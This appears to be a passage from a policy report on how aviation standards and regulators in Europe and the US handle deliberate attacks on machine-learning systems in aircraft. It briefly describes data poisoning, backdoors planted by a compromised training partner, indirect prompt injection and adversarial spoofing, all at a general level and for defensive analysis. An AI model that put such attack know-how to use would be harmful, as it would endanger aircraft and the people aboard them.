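The association's main criticism in that paper was that the aviation standard for machine learning then in preparation covered accidental errors but ignored deliberate attacks. Two committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, are writing the standard jointly, and it is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The association argued that existing standards might help to secure a model's software on the aircraft but would not fully protect the aircraft from tampering with the training data. Without guidance on this, manufacturers might be unable to show that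 a learned system was secure, and regulators could not then approve it. The association wanted the first issue of the standard to cover security. The paper's chairs came from GE Aerospace and Boeing, which would have to do much of the extra work, so the complaint is more credible.

The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 will probably not cover information security. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting that August, put information security and human factors outside the scope of issue 1. WG-114 had approved a subgroup on information security only in July, and the subgroup was still writing its charter. The draft described in the presentation could change, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a separate report on the security concerns of AI in aviation, which suggests that the committees still plan to keep the subject out of the main standard.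 The committees have accepted the criticism, but the report is also a draft, and assessing concerns comes well before setting requirements.

The main standard, ED-324, is also late. Its first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committees were aiming for June 2026 when they gave the presentation. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and the target is now 31 December.

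Issue 1 will apply only to models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It won't yet cover reinforcement learning, which was used in the simulated attacks on conflict resolution. The standard also goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it for software whose failure would have the two most serious kinds of effect. This limit also gives some protection against attackers, since it keeps learned models out of jobs where a failure would be most dangerous. However, a level normally reflects the effect of a failure on one aircraft, but an attacker can repeat an attack on a frozen model across a whole fleet.

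The draft is still far from a security standard. According to the presentation, it treats the hardware that supports a model, including sensors and data links, as hardware that fails at random. That is reasonable for a broken antenna, but false transponder replies and false satellite signals also arrive through sensors and data links, and they are not random.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, reports that regulators are expected to recognise the AI standard as a means of compliance. It also describes how the standard builds on existing software and hardware guidelines. If regulators recognise the standard before the security work is finished, a manufacturer could meet it in full and still need another way to show that its model resists attack.

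General AI standards have moved faster. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles for securing AI from design to retirement. The standard covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), also covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. An avionics company could borrow from both, although neither was written for aircraft certification.

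### EASA's proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 under rulemaking task RMT.0742. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone pilots, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

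The same article describes a risk assessment that combines five classes of harm with a likelihood per operating hour. For example, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. A proposal based only on such a scale would miss most of the attacks discussed here, as the landing example shows.

EASA's wider framework covers information security in an earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. EASA asks applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning adds, plan how to reduce them, and check that the protections work. This is close to what the Aerospace Industries Association wanted, but a concept paper is guidance and is not binding by itself.

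For robustness, EASA wants evidence that a model works reliably throughout its declared operating conditions, including abnormal and extreme cases. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent, so they should not go out of date whenever researchers find a new attack. But a regulator has to judge whether a particular manufacturer tested against the right attacks, and in the earlier experiments, how robust a model appeared depended heavily on which attacks were used.

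EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and cyber threats once a system is in use. It also expects people to have a workable way to override the system and recover. It suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. On that basis, a regulator could ask when crews last practised without the system, but the wording does not require this.

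The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, about a month later than first planned. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

### The concept paper of June 2026

On 3 June EASA released a further concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. The paper extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which raise harder security questions. A pilot who saw flat ground below could recognise a false terrain warning, but a Level 3 system may have nobody in a position to doubt it, so detecting false warnings would depend more on the runtime monitors described earlier.

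EASA calls the paper a "vector of exploration" and will revise it before continuing with its AI strategy. Manufacturers can therefore use it to anticipate what regulators may ask for, but they are not required to follow it.

Regulators approve machine-learning systems one at a time. In 2023, EASA was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has drafted its own special condition, *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which refers to EASA's first concept paper. Case-by-case approval lets a regulator ask for security evidence before general rules exist. But each condition applies only to the project it was written for, and outsiders may never learn what tests the manufacturer ran.

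The approval process may also continue after the system enters service. CAPA reports that EASA planned to assess the safety of an AI traffic detector continuously once aircraft were using it. This would help find errors that testing missed. Whether it would reveal an attack depends on what the equipment records.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. The older aviation standards don't cover these attacks as explicitly.

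For aircraft, however, these requirements apply only indirectly. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the requirements into account. EASA wrote its November proposal in response. Until that proposal and its successor become binding, the Act changes little for an engineer trying to certify a runway detector. The Act would apply directly to an airline that used AI to select job applicants, because aviation safety law doesn't cover recruitment.

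### Part-IS and the organisations behind a model

Part-IS is a set of EU rules on information security in organisations rather than in aircraft. It has applied to airports and to companies that design and build aircraft since 16 October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control providers since 22 February 2026. Akyurek (2026) explains in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* that each organisation needs an information security management system suited to its size and risks. The organisation must assess threats that could affect safety, consider its suppliers, detect and respond to incidents, and report certain incidents and weaknesses to the authorities.

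The rules apply to learned models without singling them out. An airline that uses a model to predict engine life, for example, should identify the sensor readings and the supplier's training data as things an attacker could alter. It would then estimate the possible consequences of a false prediction, decide who checks unusual predictions, and arrange for the supplier to report any break-in. If several airlines train the model together, each also has to consider the others a risk, because a single compromised partner planted a backdoor in the experiment by Mitra and colleagues.

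Akyurek notes that organisations have from February 2026 until August 2027 to show that their systems work fully in practice. An airline can therefore be compliant today even if it has hardly used its procedures. Possible penalties include fines of up to 4% of annual turnover and the loss of an approval.

Part-IS is strongest against attacks on ground data and training, which require access to an organisation. An attacker who transmits false signals from a car park never enters an airline's network. The airline may still have to consider how such signals affect its operations, but it doesn't control the transmitter and usually can't change the receiver.

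### The United States

The FAA has no general rule for certifying learned systems. In 2024 it published a roadmap that separates models frozen after training from those that continue to learn. An earlier draft, which the Aerospace Industries Association reviewed, would have allowed AI first in low-risk applications and called for designers to plan for AI failures. Unlike EASA's roadmap, the draft did not specifically address cybersecurity. In July 2026 Military & Aerospace Electronics still described the FAA's guidance on AI as in development.

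For years, the FAA has set cybersecurity conditions for conventional aircraft systems project by project. In 2024, it proposed a general rule that would largely write these conditions into its standard regulations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' 2026 article *Cybersecurity challenges grow across connected aircraft and satellite networks* mentions the proposal but no final rule. Without a final rule, the FAA can still impose similar conditions on new aircraft.

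American oversight seems weaker for the radio signals and networks around the aircraft. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a September report by Congress's auditors, found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the protections. The agency also lacked a defined way to detect all such threats in real time. False collision advisories continued near Reagan National Airport over the first week of March 2025, and live monitoring might have located the source sooner.

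GAO also examined the text messages that crews exchange with controllers and airlines. The messaging applications have weak authentication and encryption, so an attacker could intercept messages or send false ones. One example in the report is a fraudulent cancellation of a flight's clearance. These are conventional systems, but a language-model assistant that summarised such a message would pass on the false information even if it resisted every hidden instruction.

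The FAA fully followed only two of eight recommended practices for cooperating with others and partly followed the other six. It also had no set procedures for sharing information with companies outside its existing groups. GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf.

Accepting a recommendation doesn't mean the work will be done soon. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, an earlier audit of 45 of the FAA's most important ground systems found outdated security controls and known weaknesses that the agency had failed to track and fix. The FAA promised to carry out the audit's recommendations by 31 December. Some years before, according to GAO, it had accepted five of six recommendations on avionics security but rejected the other, which called for periodic independent testing. The Boeing 737 demonstration supports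 the case for such tests, because university researchers found that weakness, not a regulator.

The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) divide responsibility for aviation cybersecurity. A 2024 law gave the FAA sole authority to write cybersecurity rules for civil aircraft, while the TSA regulates the security of aviation companies' systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some companies found TSA rules from 2023 confusing because they had thought the FAA was their regulator. An attack that began in an airline's network and ended with false data on an aircraft would involve both agencies.

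### Military tests

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and armed forces approve their own aircraft. The clearest public test requirement is in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires realistic tests to show that such weapons work as intended against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This addresses adversarial attacks more directly than any failure rate does, because testers must assume that the enemy will respond.

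The directive applies to weapons, including some in which a person selects the target. It appears not to cover software that only sorts drone footage for analysts, as in Project Maven. The directive also requires a kind of test that the department is still learning to carry out through DARPA's SABER programme.

### Before approval and after an attack

The table compares what authorities can demand at each stage. Ordinary airworthiness law lets them order changes to aircraft in service or ground them, whether the equipment involved is conventional or uses machine learning.

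| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Before approval | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft security requirements | General rule in Europe; conditions for individual projects in the US | Analysis of electronic threats and evidence of protection | Changes to the aircraft, limits on its use or grounding |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Evidence about data, training and performance; no security requirements expected in issue 1 | No powers of its own |
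| EASA's AI proposal | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments | Risk assessment, robustness evidence, a workable human role | Monitoring in service, once binding |
| Part-IS | In force, with full effectiveness due by August 2027 | A security management system in the organisation | Response, reporting, corrective action and possible fines |
| Directive 3000.09 | US military policy for weapons | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | New tests after changes to the system |

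The powers in the last column are of little use unless someone recognises the attack. Security staff usually look for break-ins, but a painted pattern leaves no suspicious login or malware. If the landing system doesn't store its camera images, investigators may see only that the model made a mistake. A requirement to keep the images for some time after each flight would let investigators run them through the model again, and it would be cheap compared with the rest of certification.

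Repairing a learned model also takes time. Engineers can retrain it on examples of the attack, but they then have to verify the new version, and the regulator has to approve it before airlines install it. Until then, the regulator's safest option may be to order the system switched off on every aircraft that carries it. An attacker could therefore deny airlines the system with one convincing demonstration.
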